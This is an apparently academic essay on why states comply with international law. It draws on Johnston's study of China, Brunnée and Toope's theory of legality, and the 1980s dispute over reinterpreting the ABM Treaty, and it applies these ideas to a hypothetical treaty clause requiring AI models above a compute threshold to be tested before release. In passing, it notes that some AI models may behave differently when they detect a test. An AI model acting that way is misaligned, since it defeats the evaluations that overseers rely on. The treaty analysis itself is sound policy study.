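Germany and Ukraine were deciding whom to count as a citizen. Advanced AI is closer to arms control, where a state that accepts a limit may lose ground to a rival. In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied how Chinese diplomats behaved in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000. China was a useful case because it was new to these institutions and had a reputation for guarding its power carefully. Johnston looked for three processes that overlap with Goodman and Jinks's: mimicking, social influence (the desire for praise and fear of blame) and persuasion.

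To exclude material explanations, Johnston concentrated on cooperation that did not serve China's material power, looking for commitments that limited its forces relative to those of its rivals. He checked whether aid or threats had produced them. He then looked for the signs that each process should leave. A state that is mimicking adopts other states' procedures before it knows whether they suit it. A state under social influence tends to give way when it is isolated, and its officials talk about the country's image. If officials have been persuaded, those who attended the meetings should argue differently from colleagues who didn't, even at home, where they have no foreign audience to please.

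After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, it needed position papers, specialists and a way to coordinate its ministries, so it mimicked how other delegations worked. These arrangements gave more Chinese officials a career in arms control, and China's present AI safety bodies might develop in the same way even if they began as copies of foreign ones. The clearest sign of persuasion is from the ASEAN Regional Forum, an informal Asian security dialogue that started in 1994. Chinese officials were suspicious of it at first, but within a few years some of those who handled it were defending multilateral talks inside their own government.

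The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the most important of Johnston's cases, because it limited a weapons program directly. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in test data. China demanded an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions but gave way in June 1996, when it had almost no support left, and signed the treaty that September. Johnston argues that Chinese leaders did so because they did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world wanted.

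I think social influence is a plausible explanation of the timing.

Pressure to conform explains why China gave way when it did, but material interest may explain why it could accept signing the treaty. China finished its last series of tests before it signed, so it may already have had the data it needed most, and it had still not ratified the treaty when Johnston's book came out. A good image can also help with trade and reassure neighbors. Still, the case makes it hard to argue that a major power ignores what other states think when its weapons are at stake. Checkel adds that inexperienced officials were easier to persuade in China as well as in weaker Eastern European states, so the effect is probably not just weak countries deferring to strong ones.

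### Promises on paper

Governments often ratify treaties and adopt liberal constitutions while their police carry on as before, especially in human rights. Sociologists call this gap between form and practice decoupling. Alvarez thought acculturation, or pressure to conform, could explain why a state ratifies a treaty against forced disappearances, but not why its agents would stop making people disappear.

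Goodman and Jinks had used decoupling as evidence for their theory, since a government that had been persuaded would not behave that way. But they denied that decoupling had to last. An empty promise can give local campaigners legitimacy and something to cite in court. It also creates expectations, which put pressure on the government to live up to a rule it has publicly endorsed. Other states learn that ratification alone means little, and begin to expect legislation, and later results, before they give a government any credit.

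All three are possible, but the evidence in 2005 was thin. Goodman and Jinks relied partly on a study of human rights treaties by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, though they had reservations about how it measured abuses. The study found that ratifying a treaty did not by itself improve a government's conduct and was sometimes associated with worse conduct, but that links to international civil society did improve it. This fits the argument about campaigners, but it offers little hope for countries where campaigners can't operate. In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008), Goodman and Jinks still treated the possibility that acculturation might institutionalize non-compliance as an important objection.

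### One AI agreement, three designs

The three mechanisms matter in practice because they lead to conflicting recommendations for treaty drafters. Goodman and Jinks concentrated on who may join a treaty, how precise its rules should be and what happens after a violation.

If a treaty relies on material inducement, it should reserve its benefits for members and keep out states that won't comply, because exclusion is part of the penalty. If it relies on persuasion, it should include the states that doubt its rules, since persuading them requires their participation. If it relies on pressure to conform, the case for broad membership is mixed, because a larger group exerts more pressure but a group that admits everyone carries less prestige.

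Penalties also need precise rules, so that members can agree that a breach has occurred. General wording is better for persuasion because it leaves officials something to discuss and lets them connect the rule to what they already believe. For acculturation, the rule should call for something that other states can easily see and copy. But precision can put states off joining. Alvarez notes that a fairly precise duty on extradition kept Britain out of the Genocide Convention for a long time.

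Suppose that several countries agree that no company may release a highly capable AI model until someone has tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The treaty could take these forms:

| | Material inducement | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join** | Only states that accept inspections, which then get access to advanced chips | Every state with a leading AI developer, including the doubters | As many states as possible, around a respected core |
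| **The rule** | Named tests and pass marks for models above a set amount of computing power | A general duty to test adequately, which experts work out in closed meetings | Each member sets up a testing body and publishes a yearly report |
| **After a violation** | Loss of chip supplies | Private review by other members' experts, then technical help | Public criticism that stresses how many members comply |

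The inducement version could work on a country that depends on imported chips. It would work less well on the United States, which few countries are in a position to punish, and the version's list of tests would soon be out of date. The persuasion version would have had its best chance while AI safety was a new subject and few officials had firm views. Now that AI safety is part of commercial and military rivalry, high-level talks would probably look more like the committee on minorities than the one on nationality. A small working group on test methods might still do better. The acculturation version would probably attract the most members, but some of their testing bodies might never get access to a model.

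The three designs can interfere with each other, so combining them is not a simple solution. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports that when Israeli day-care centers started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. They kept coming late after the fines ended. Publicity can also backfire, because if a treaty body announces that most members are breaking a rule, it tells each of them that breaking it is normal.

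Drafters could reduce the conflict by using different mechanisms for different duties. Penalties suit things that inspectors can count, such as undeclared computing clusters, while closed expert meetings suit the question of what makes a test adequate. Acculturation could help spread testing bodies to countries without them, but it may be too slow to rely on for other duties. Goodman and Jinks thought building a lasting global human rights culture might reasonably take another twenty to forty years, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

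## What makes a rule binding as law when nobody can enforce it?

Coercion, persuasion and pressure to conform can get a government to follow almost any rule, including a voluntary code or diplomatic etiquette, so they don't explain what difference it makes that a rule is law. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Austin defined law as the commands of a sovereign, backed by threats, and by that definition international law is not really law. *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* (2011) treats this as a recurring problem, even though many international lawyers have lost interest in it.

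Consent alone can't explain why a treaty is binding, though lawyers usually give it as the reason. Consent binds a state only if there is already a rule that agreements bind those who make them, and a state can't have become subject to that rule merely by agreeing to it, as the Foreign Office lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice argued in 1956. Consent also does little to explain why a government would feel bound decades later, when the officials who signed have retired.

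Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope (2010), two international lawyers, offered another answer in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law*. They call their theory interactional because they think obligation grows out of the way governments and others deal with one another through a rule. In their view, a legal rule has to rest on shared understandings and meet certain criteria of legality, and people have to keep using it in ways that meet those criteria too. A treaty can be formally valid without all this, but Brunnée and Toope would expect hardly anyone to feel bound by it.

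Shared understandings start with agreement that an activity needs a rule, and then extend to roughly what the rule should be. Norm entrepreneurs and epistemic communities (networks of recognized experts whom policymakers consult) can spread these understandings. Participants need a common idea of what they are doing together and why, but they don't need the same goals or values.

### Eight ways to fail at making law

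The criteria of legality come from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who introduced them in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king named Rex. Rex sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. He begins by deciding each case separately, so nobody can find a rule in his decisions. He writes a code but keeps it secret. He then announces his rulings only after people have acted. When he publishes a code, nobody can understand it. A clearer version contradicts itself, and the next demands the impossible, such as answering a royal summons within ten seconds. By the time a workable code is ready, circumstances have changed, and Rex has to amend it every day. In the end, his judgments bear no relation to the code.

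Fuller's criteria are the opposites of these failures. Law should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, consistent, possible to follow, reasonably stable and applied as written. Several of these criteria overlap with the properties that Franck thought gave a rule its pull toward compliance.

Brunnée and Toope's central claim is that people become committed to a rule that meets the criteria, a commitment Fuller called fidelity. *Interactional international law* (2011) explains that people can reason with such a rule because they share a standard for planning what to do and judging what others have done. The relationship is also reciprocal, since a government can expect citizens to keep its rules only if they can expect its officials to apply them. This reciprocity is more direct between states, because the same governments write, follow and apply the rules. Brunnée and Toope therefore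 see legal obligation as an internalized commitment rather than a duty imposed from outside and backed by a penalty.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Fuller's criteria had more to do with efficiency than with morality, and remarked that a poisoner has principles of good technique too. Rationalists similarly object that clear and stable rules make other states easier to predict, so a state may follow them for its own benefit without being committed to them. Brunnée and Toope reply that the criteria do more than send signals, but their evidence is three case studies, on climate change, torture and the use of force, and commitment is hard to separate from self-interest in such studies. A better test would compare rules that require similar sacrifices but differ in how well they meet the criteria.

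### Keeping a rule in use

Brunnée and Toope (2018) argue in *International Law and the Practice of Legality* that adopting a treaty is often only the start of making law. A rule stays binding through a practice of legality, in which people continue to interpret the rule, argue from it, carry it out and protest breaches in ways that themselves meet Fuller's criteria. A rule can survive a violation if other governments, courts or officials treat it as a violation, which Brunnée and Toope think happened when American officials tried to redefine torture after 2001. If breaches become common and nobody defends the rule, it erodes, even if it remains in the treaty.

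Krisch, Yildiz and Martínez Esponda (2026), in *Change in international law paths, processes, power*, studied 25 cases in eight areas of law and found that legal actors constantly create new rules and understandings through practice, even though formal change is difficult. This supports Brunnée and Toope's view that the text is only part of the law. It gives weaker support to their view of what makes law binding, because practice can change a rule for reasons unrelated to Fuller's criteria.

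Koh's theory and Brunnée and Toope's mostly answer different questions. Koh explains how a rule gets from a treaty conference into a statute or a manual, and who puts it there, while Brunnée and Toope explain why the people handling it would regard it as an obligation. Much of what Koh calls internalization, such as a court ruling or a legal adviser's objection, would also count as a practice of legality. But Koh did not say which kinds of rule become habits, whereas Brunnée and Toope would expect a vague or constantly changing rule not to take hold, however many forums it passes through.

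### The climate regime

Brunnée and Toope use the climate regime as an example of law growing without much agreement on substance. The 1992 UN climate convention mainly set up procedures, including regular conferences and national reports. The officials, campaigners, business lobbyists and scientists who take part want very different things, but they all have a working knowledge of the science, the legal vocabulary and the main points in dispute. In 2011 Brunnée and Toope judged that this community had built resilient procedures over about twenty years, but that the substantive rules were still unfinished.

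One of the climate regime's most influential ideas is that all countries share responsibility for the climate, but richer ones are expected to do more. The principle's legal status is ambiguous, yet it has shaped the negotiations throughout. Brunnée and Toope use it to argue that a "soft" principle can sometimes have more force than a formally binding rule.

Formal consent worked less well for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. In 2012 the parties agreed on an amendment with new targets for the years to 2020, but it did not get enough ratifications to enter into force until the last day of 2020. *International Environmental Law and Climate* (2021) concludes that the rules on consent, entry into force and amendment held back a long-term regime covering all states. The Paris Agreement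 of 2015 escaped some of these constraints by giving more weight to state sovereignty. Each country chooses its own target, and Rajamani's *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment* explains that the agreement's duties mostly concern procedure and conduct.

The example supports the theory less than it first seems to. Buser, in *National climate litigation and the international rule of law*, finds that the climate treaties lack binding legal force, clarity and rules that courts can apply, so they do poorly on at least one of Fuller's criteria. The procedures have also come under strain. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, though many submitted them later that year. A community of practice has kept the regime going for more than three decades, which is an achievement given how much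 its members disagree. But global emissions are higher than when the regime began, so it is hard to argue that the practice has produced a strong commitment to cutting them.

### Scoring a rule on testing AI models

Like Koh's theory, this one is hard to disprove after the fact. If a rule fades, the theory's defenders can always say it lacked a practice of legality. A fairer test would score a rule's practice of legality before anyone knows whether the rule will last.

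Brunnée and Toope similarly assessed the responsibility to protect, the idea that other countries should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, and concluded that it was not yet law. They thought the version that governments endorsed at a UN summit in 2005 was clearer because it tied the responsibility to international crimes, and consistent with existing law because it left decisions on force to the Security Council. But the Council would decide case by case, and its permanent members could veto action, so the idea was less clear, stable and general than law should be. States were also not acting on it consistently.

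The same exercise works for a hypothetical AI treaty with this clause: "Each party shall ensure that no developer in its territory releases an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the developer has tested it for dangerous capabilities." The number is a compute threshold, a limit based on the amount of computation used to train the model. The scores below are rough judgments about the clause as written.

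| Criterion | Score | Why | Risk from fast technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | Fair | It covers every large developer, but only in countries that join | High: dangerous models may fall below the threshold |
| **Public** | Good | Anyone can read the treaty, though some tests may have to stay secret | Low |
| **Not retroactive** | Good | It applies to future releases | Medium: new dangers may turn up in models already released |
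| **Clear** | Fair | The number is precise, but "dangerous capabilities" and "releases" are not | High: developers may dispute which computing counts |
| **Consistent** | Fair | Sharing a model with testers could conflict with secrecy or export rules | Medium |
| **Possible to follow** | Fair | Developers can run tests but cannot prove that a model is safe | High: tests may lag behind what models can do |
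| **Stable** | Poor | The treaty fixes one number for a changing technology | Very high |
| **Applied as written** | Unknown | It depends on what officials do | High: pressure to grant waivers grows as releases speed up |

Treaty law helps with some of these. Brunnée and Toope point out that the 1969 Vienna Convention, which sets the general rules for treaties, covers written treaties, requires their registration and presumes they don't apply retroactively. It can do much less about the threshold.

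But the threshold is only a proxy for danger. As developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, a model below the threshold can become as dangerous as an older one above it. If governments leave the number alone, the rule stays stable but gradually stops serving its purpose, and developers will notice that it catches harmless models and misses risky ones. If governments keep changing the number, they repeat Rex's mistake of amending the law daily.

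The clause also falls short on clarity. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, or improve a model by letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. The clause does not settle whether the computing involved counts toward the total, or whether a company "releases" a model when only its own staff use it.

Whether developers can follow the clause depends on what "tested" means. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has none. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Developers can therefore meet a duty to run specified tests competently, but not a duty to prove a model safe.

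Drafters could deal with some of this by moving the number and the list of tests into an annex. The treaty would fix who may change the annex, on what evidence and with how much notice, so that the details could change while the procedure stayed stable. Many environmental treaties work roughly this way, and Brunnée and Toope think that reliable procedures can give agreement on substance time to grow. However, governments would be accepting a rule that others might later make stricter, and the climate regime's procedures have run for decades without solving the problem.

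A better text would still meet only part of what the theory requires. Companies and government institutes already test some models, but governments would also need to agree on which abilities are unacceptable and object when another member let an untested model through.

### Where does the obligation come from?

International Theory (2011) published a symposium on Brunnée and Toope's book, with essays by three critics. Dunoff (2011), in *What is the purpose of international law?*, found the book valuable but asked whether the stylistic habits of legal philosophy might hinder its aims. The question is fair, because Brunnée and Toope give a general account of what makes law distinctive, as legal philosophers usually do, but a diplomat would also want to know how clear a rule must be, or how many violations it can survive.

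The doubts that the Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi raised in his essay *The mystery of legal obligation* rest on his long-held view that a competent lawyer can justify any course of action, even a departure from a clear rule, by moving between rules, exceptions and the reasons behind them. *The blinkered discipline?* (Roth-Isigkeit, 2017) defends this view. If it is right, clear wording settles less than Fuller's list suggests. Koskenniemi also distrusted the word "legitimacy", which Brunnée and Toope rely on. He thought it gave audiences "a warm feeling" without committing the speaker to anything, and he feared that loosening the formal definition of law would mainly help powerful states.

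Christian Reus-Smit, a political scientist, argued in 2003 that the usual explanations of legal obligation were inadequate. He suggested that people once felt bound by international law because they thought it upheld a divinely ordained order. This complicates Brunnée and Toope's theory, because it suggests that Fuller's criteria may create commitment only among people who already believe in the system. Roth-Isigkeit cites Reus-Smit's symposium essay, *Obligation through practice* (2011), as a critical reading of their theory.

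Brunnée and Toope ended the symposium with a reply, *History, mystery, and mastery*. They answer most of these objections in their other essays. They argue that lawyers may disagree about what a rule means but still have to argue by standards that other lawyers recognize. They think this requirement restrains powerful states better than form alone, and cite the failed attempts to establish a legal doctrine of "preventive war" after 2001. That example looks weaker after the uses of force in 2026, though under their theory it also matters how strongly other states objected. They also say that law has no single point of origin and that the criteria last because people keep using them, which probably won't satisfy anyone looking for a deeper foundation.

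### Is a valid signature enough?

Legal positivists think the existence of a law depends on its source, not its merits. On this view, a validly ratified treaty binds its members even if it is vague or out of date. Roth-Isigkeit gives the example of a red light at a deserted country crossing at night. Stopping would make nobody safer, but a driver who goes through has still broken the law, and others can criticize them for that reason alone. Unlike Koh's driver, who keeps left on an empty road out of habit, this driver has a duty to stop whatever their habits are.

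Roth-Isigkeit also objects that Fuller's criteria don't distinguish law from other cooperative arrangements. An AI company's internal testing policy could score higher than the treaty clause on most rows of the table and still be only a company policy. And if legal status depends on such qualities, a government accused of a breach can easily avoid discussing what it did by arguing that the rule was never really law. For example, a government that wanted to let a company release an untested model could say that the compute threshold had become obsolete and no longer bound anyone.

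This is a strong objection, but Brunnée and Toope don't dismiss consent or form. They see a written treaty as a way to fix an understanding so that many governments can use it, and they don't think one state's breach can destroy a rule that others uphold. The two sides are also closer than they seem, because Hart held that the test officials use to identify valid law exists only as a practice among them. A court deciding whether the testing clause binds a state should look at the ratification and the text. But the ratification doesn't show whether officials will still take the clause seriously once its threshold is out of date, and the interactional theory is more useful for judging that.

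## Did the ABM Treaty reinterpretation dispute show a treaty norm holding from within?

In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed weapons tests that every administration since 1972 had thought it banned. It never carried out those tests, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the old reading. No court ruled on the question. Koh treats the episode as a success for transnational legal process, in which senators, former negotiators, lawyers and allied governments argued for the old reading until it prevailed.

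### What the treaty banned

Article I of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against each other's long-range missiles. The treaty rested on an argument that American scientists and strategists had spent years explaining to both governments, that a shield on one side would push the other to build more missiles. Article III allowed each side two small sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors each. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

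Lawyers later disagreed about whether Article V covered technologies that nobody had used for missile defense in 1972, such as lasers, and therefore whether a country could develop and test them in space. Both sides accepted that the treaty allowed research, allowed tests of new technology at fixed sites on land, and forbade either country to deploy a new kind of defense without further agreement.

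The dispute was over Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, any system with that purpose is an ABM system, and the list only describes what such systems contained in 1972. An orbiting laser built to destroy missiles is therefore an ABM system, and Article V bans testing it. On the broad reading, the list is part of the definition, so Article V covers only systems made of interceptors, launchers and radars. The laser then falls under Agreed Statement D, an understanding attached to the treaty, which commits the two sides to discuss and agree on specific limits if either creates ABM systems "based on other physical principles". The statement refers to deployment but not testing.

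Serious arguments supported the broad reading. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, asked why anyone would have written Agreed Statement D if Article V already covered new technology. The drafters also knew how to restrict testing, because they did so expressly in other provisions. When Secretary of State William Rogers sent the treaty to Congress in 1972, he wrote that it would not permit the deployment of a new kind of system, but did not say that it banned testing one.

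In *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the political scientist Frances Harbour (1989) checked both readings against the text, the negotiating record and the two countries' later behavior. She accepted that the narrow reading makes parts of the treaty overlap, but still found it much stronger. The word "currently" would be pointless if the treaty's list of components were closed, and Agreed Statement D refers to the new devices as "ABM systems".

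The negotiating record is less clear. American negotiators had instructions to seek a ban on testing futuristic mobile systems, and proposed wording that named "other devices" able to do the work of interceptors, launchers and radars. The Soviet side offered a shorter text. On September 15, 1971, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that this text covered "any type of present or future components", and the Americans then dropped their phrase. But that fall, Soviet negotiators continued to object to limits on future systems. Harbour thinks they were objecting to limits on fixed systems, which they had not yet accepted, and were worried that the treaty might restrict their air defenses.

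Later practice mostly favors the narrow reading. From 1979 to 1985, the US government's annual reports to Congress on the effects of its weapons programs treated the ban on space tests as covering new technology. A Soviet general responsible for arms control said the same in a 1983 interview. But neither country had been able to build a weapon using that technology, so their restraint is weaker evidence than their statements.

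### From a television interview to a Senate condition

Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop a defense against nuclear missiles, in a speech on March 23, 1983. Two days later, the White House announced a directive to begin planning the research (Reagan Library, 1983). Koh mistakenly dates SDI to 1985. The date matters because officials planned SDI under the narrow reading for more than two years before the administration claimed that the treaty allowed more.

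On October 6, 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on *Meet the Press* that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defenses based on new physical concepts. McFarlane (1985), in *Meeting With the National Security Planning Group*, told Reagan that this reading had come to light while officials were examining the treaty to find the boundaries of the SDI program. The officials' search for leeway helps explain why critics distrusted the reading, though it does not make the reading wrong.

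The next day Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control, wrote McFarlane a secret memorandum titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. He described the legal question as ambiguous and advised against expanding the program. One of his arguments was that if Washington read single sentences in isolation to free its own program, it would weaken its case against the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and another agreed statement permitted large radars for that purpose. The American complaint therefore depended on interpreting that statement in light of the whole treaty.

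Allied governments and members of Congress also objected. The CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985) reproduces slides for an October 11 meeting of Reagan's advisers that list preserving the treaty among the allies' wishes. In a directive issued the same day, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan found the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. On October 14, Secretary of State George Shultz told a meeting of NATO legislators that the question was therefore moot.

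The issue came back in December 1986, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked Reagan to restructure SDI around the broad reading. Weinberger wanted to test whether a small rocket fired from orbit could hit a missile. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987) is a note-taker's record of the discussion on February 3, 1987. Nobody in the room defended the narrow reading as correct. Reagan asked why he could not go ahead without telling Congress. Frank Carlucci, his new national security adviser, replied that the 1985 directive contained commitments and that Congress, if surprised, could cut the program's money. Shultz wanted five or six months to complete the legal work and win support. Attorney General Edwin Meese thought three would be enough and called for a massive sales effort.

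By then the Democrats controlled the Senate, and Sam Nunn of Georgia chaired its Armed Services Committee. Nunn reviewed the classified negotiating record himself and gave speeches on it from March to May 1987. He concluded that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate in 1972 and that Karpov's assurance had settled the matter with the Soviets. He also pointed out that supporters of the broad reading had found no official American statement before October 1985 that expressly allowed space tests of the new technology. The Chayeses also joined the argument. GovInfo's *Chayes, Abram and Antonia*, an index entry for the Congressional Record, lists an article of theirs, subtitled "Great Reinterpretation Caper", in the March 13 issue.

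Abraham Sofaer, who held the State Department post that Koh later filled, answered with a 300-page study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he found that the text was ambiguous, that the negotiations justified the broad reading, and that the Senate had been given a misleading account in 1972. The study worsened the quarrel with the Senate because it implied that a president could describe a treaty one way to senators and later apply it another way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* reported that Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the study's final part, on later practice, took 113 pages to explain a few lines of treaty text and did not contain one explicit statement, American or Soviet, against the traditional reading.

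Congress refused to fund any test in fiscal years 1987 and 1988 that went beyond the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, although the administration persuaded it not to tie the limit expressly to the treaty. In December 1987, Shultz gave up trying to win Congress and Moscow over to the broad reading and said he would seek approval for individual tests instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Switching Tactics on ABM Pact, Shultz Says*. In May 1988, the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on the condition that no future president could reinterpret it in a way that contradicted what administration witnesses had told the Senate. In July 1993, the Clinton administration informed the Senate that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was correct.

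### Koh's argument, premise by premise

Koh reasons by elimination, and his argument has five steps:

1. The United States adopted the broad reading in 1985 and had abandoned it by 1993.
2. Its strategic interests stayed roughly the same over those years.
3. It was a liberal democracy throughout, so a change of national identity cannot explain the reversal.
4. Its allies preferred the narrow reading throughout, so a change in allied pressure cannot explain it either.
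5. The legal process therefore made the difference.

This kind of argument works only if the factors were constant and the list of alternatives is complete. The outcome it sets out to explain is also a problem, because although American officials changed their legal position twice, the Reagan administration, as Harbour notes, never went beyond the narrow reading in practice. A good explanation has to cover both why the tests did not take place in the 1980s and why the official reading changed in 1993, and these may have had different causes.

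The premise about identity is sound, since the country was a democracy in both 1985 and 1993, but a different party held the White House in 1993. Clinton's party had opposed the broad reading for years, so his administration could adopt the narrow one without anyone changing their mind. The legal argument may have helped make the narrow reading the Democratic position, but Koh's comparison cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the election.

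### How much did restraint cost?

Self-interest can explain why the United States kept to the narrow reading if that reading barely restricted its plans. Nitze wrote in an October 1985 memorandum that the narrow reading was enough for the planned research and testing program, even if Congress fully funded its five-year, $26 billion budget. The administration could retreat within days because it was giving up very little that it planned to use. This is the strongest evidence against treating the 1985 decision as a sacrifice made to obey the law.

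Reagan's directive that month does acknowledge that restraint meant slower progress, higher costs and more technical uncertainty. He also ordered the Pentagon to report every quarter on the opportunities it was losing. A staff paper printed with the February 1987 minutes notes that he had never received one of these reports. The staff had also asked the Pentagon several times which necessary tests the narrow reading was blocking, and had received only general answers.

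By 1987 the narrow reading was probably restricting the program more than it had before. Holmes and Weinrod listed experiments that it ruled out or weakened, including full-power tests of space lasers and tests of whether orbiting sensors could track a missile just after launch. Reagan's advisers agreed that the broad reading would make the program faster and cheaper. Weinberger's best example was a space experiment called Delta 181. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he complained on February 10 that his department had designed it to hit its target and then had to redesign it to miss.

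But the broad reading might not have allowed that test either. In *Broad Interpretation*, a March 1987 memorandum, Nitze pointed out that the weapon was a rocket that hit its target, which made it hard to distinguish from the interceptor missiles of 1972. Its infrared guidance was different, but the United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and nobody had claimed then that the treaty did not cover it. Some officials wanted an even broader reading, under which one new component would exempt an entire system. Nitze asked whether the Soviets could then escape the treaty's main limits by putting a new guidance system in the interceptors around Moscow. When Sofaer wrote *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs* in January 1988, he was still undecided about whether such a rocket could be tested in space.

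So the administration gave up some useful experiments, but it never established that the broad reading would have legalized the test it most wanted. It gave up little with its 1985 decision and more with its 1987 decision, but the Pentagon failed to show how much more.

### Allies, Moscow and the Senate

Allied pressure was not as constant as Koh's argument requires. It peaked in October 1985, and the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* attributes Shultz's retreat that month to NATO criticism. In early 1987 Reagan's staff expected that moving to the broad reading would cause trouble for Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, the British and West German leaders. By 1993 the allies had much less to complain about, because Washington had stopped pressing for the broad reading. Koh's theory also counts argument between governments as part of the legal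 process, so he cannot easily hold allied pressure constant and then credit the process with the result.

The Soviets had bargaining power of their own. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States confined SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but his staff listed a slowdown of the arms talks among the risks of adopting the broad reading. Shultz told the February 1987 meeting that the American military chiefs all thought a Soviet departure from the treaty would hurt the United States. Even an administration that cared only about its interests had good reason not to provoke one.

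The most important rival explanation is pressure from Congress. Carlucci's main warning to Reagan was about money, and Sofaer, in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists*, advised in February 1987 that a careful process would avoid a bipartisan defense of the Senate's prerogatives. Senators of both parties could object to how Reagan was reinterpreting the treaty whatever they thought of space-based lasers, because the Senate's consent would mean little if a president could later change what it had consented to. By this account, the dispute was mostly about power between the branches of government rather than the ABM Treaty itself.

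That explanation is only partly a rival to Koh's, since he includes legislatures among the forums that declare what the law is. Nunn's objection also worked because the treaty was law. He could quote the 1972 hearings and demand the negotiating record, and Sofaer had to answer him in the same terms. By contrast, the Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 agreement on offensive weapons. Reagan had respected its limits as a matter of policy, but in May 1986 he announced that he would stop. According to the State Department history, he planned to exceed them by the end of the year. The comparison is imperfect, because SALT II would have expired by then anyway and Reagan accused Moscow of breaking it. Still, he found it easier to drop SALT II's limits than to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

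The declassified minutes also show that legal concerns directly slowed officials down. In early 1987 government lawyers discovered that the American representative on the treaty's consultative commission had stated the narrow reading in May 1985, five months before McFarlane's interview. Reagan's staff warned that lawyers usually give such later practice more weight than negotiating records, on which the broad reading mainly relied. Partly for this reason, they advised him not to decide yet. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 261* records that Reagan ordered the legal work completed and told his staff to consult Congress and the allies first. Nunn published his findings while the legal work and consultations were still under way.

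Koh would call the restraint shown by Reagan and his senior advisers compliance rather than obedience, because they believed the law allowed the tests and held back mainly for fear of losing money, votes and allied support. The narrow reading looks more internalized lower down, among the people who wrote the annual reports to Congress and planned SDI. Between 1983 and 1985 they designed SDI, the president's favorite military program, around that reading, before Congress had threatened to withhold any money over the question. This is the best evidence in the case for a norm holding from within, and Koh obscures it by misdating SDI. Even so, the norm required little change from them, because they were planning early research that mostly fitted the treaty.

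### Technology, cost and the end of the Cold War

Technical failure is a weak explanation for the restraint of the 1980s. SDI was immature. In February 1987 Weinberger said he had nothing ready to deploy, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the chiefs did not know enough to decide on deployment in 1993. But the disputed tests were meant to reduce that uncertainty, so the uncertainty gave the Pentagon a reason to want them sooner.

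Technology and cost explain the later change much better. In May 1993, two months before the Clinton administration endorsed the narrow reading, Defense Secretary Les Aspin closed the SDI office and shifted its work toward ground-based defenses, mainly against shorter-range missiles. The United States also put no missile interceptors into orbit in the two decades after it left the treaty. This suggests that law was only one obstacle, and perhaps not the largest.

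The end of the Cold War cannot explain why Shultz retreated in 1985 or why he changed tactics in 1987. But by 1993 the Soviet Union had been gone for more than a year, which contradicts Koh's premise that interests stayed the same. A large space defense had lost its main purpose, but a weaker Russia could also do less to punish Washington for testing, so the change did not favor only the narrow reading. The Clinton administration chose to keep the treaty and work out its details with Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the resulting deal, which covered defenses against shorter-range missiles and would have kept the faster interceptors out of space.

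The legal process probably had most of its effect between 1985 and 1988. It delayed the Pentagon, gave opponents in Congress a respectable argument and made the broad reading harder to use. The return to the narrow reading in 1993 is easier to explain, because by then a new president had little need for the broad one.

### Leaving by the front door

Article XV let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists or rogue states, and the treaty ended for the United States in June 2002. Members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a federal court dismissed the case without ruling on whether he needed Congress's consent.

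George W. Bush did not need the broad reading, and it would not have helped him much. He wanted ground-based interceptors in Alaska to protect the whole country, which Articles I and III prohibited under either reading.

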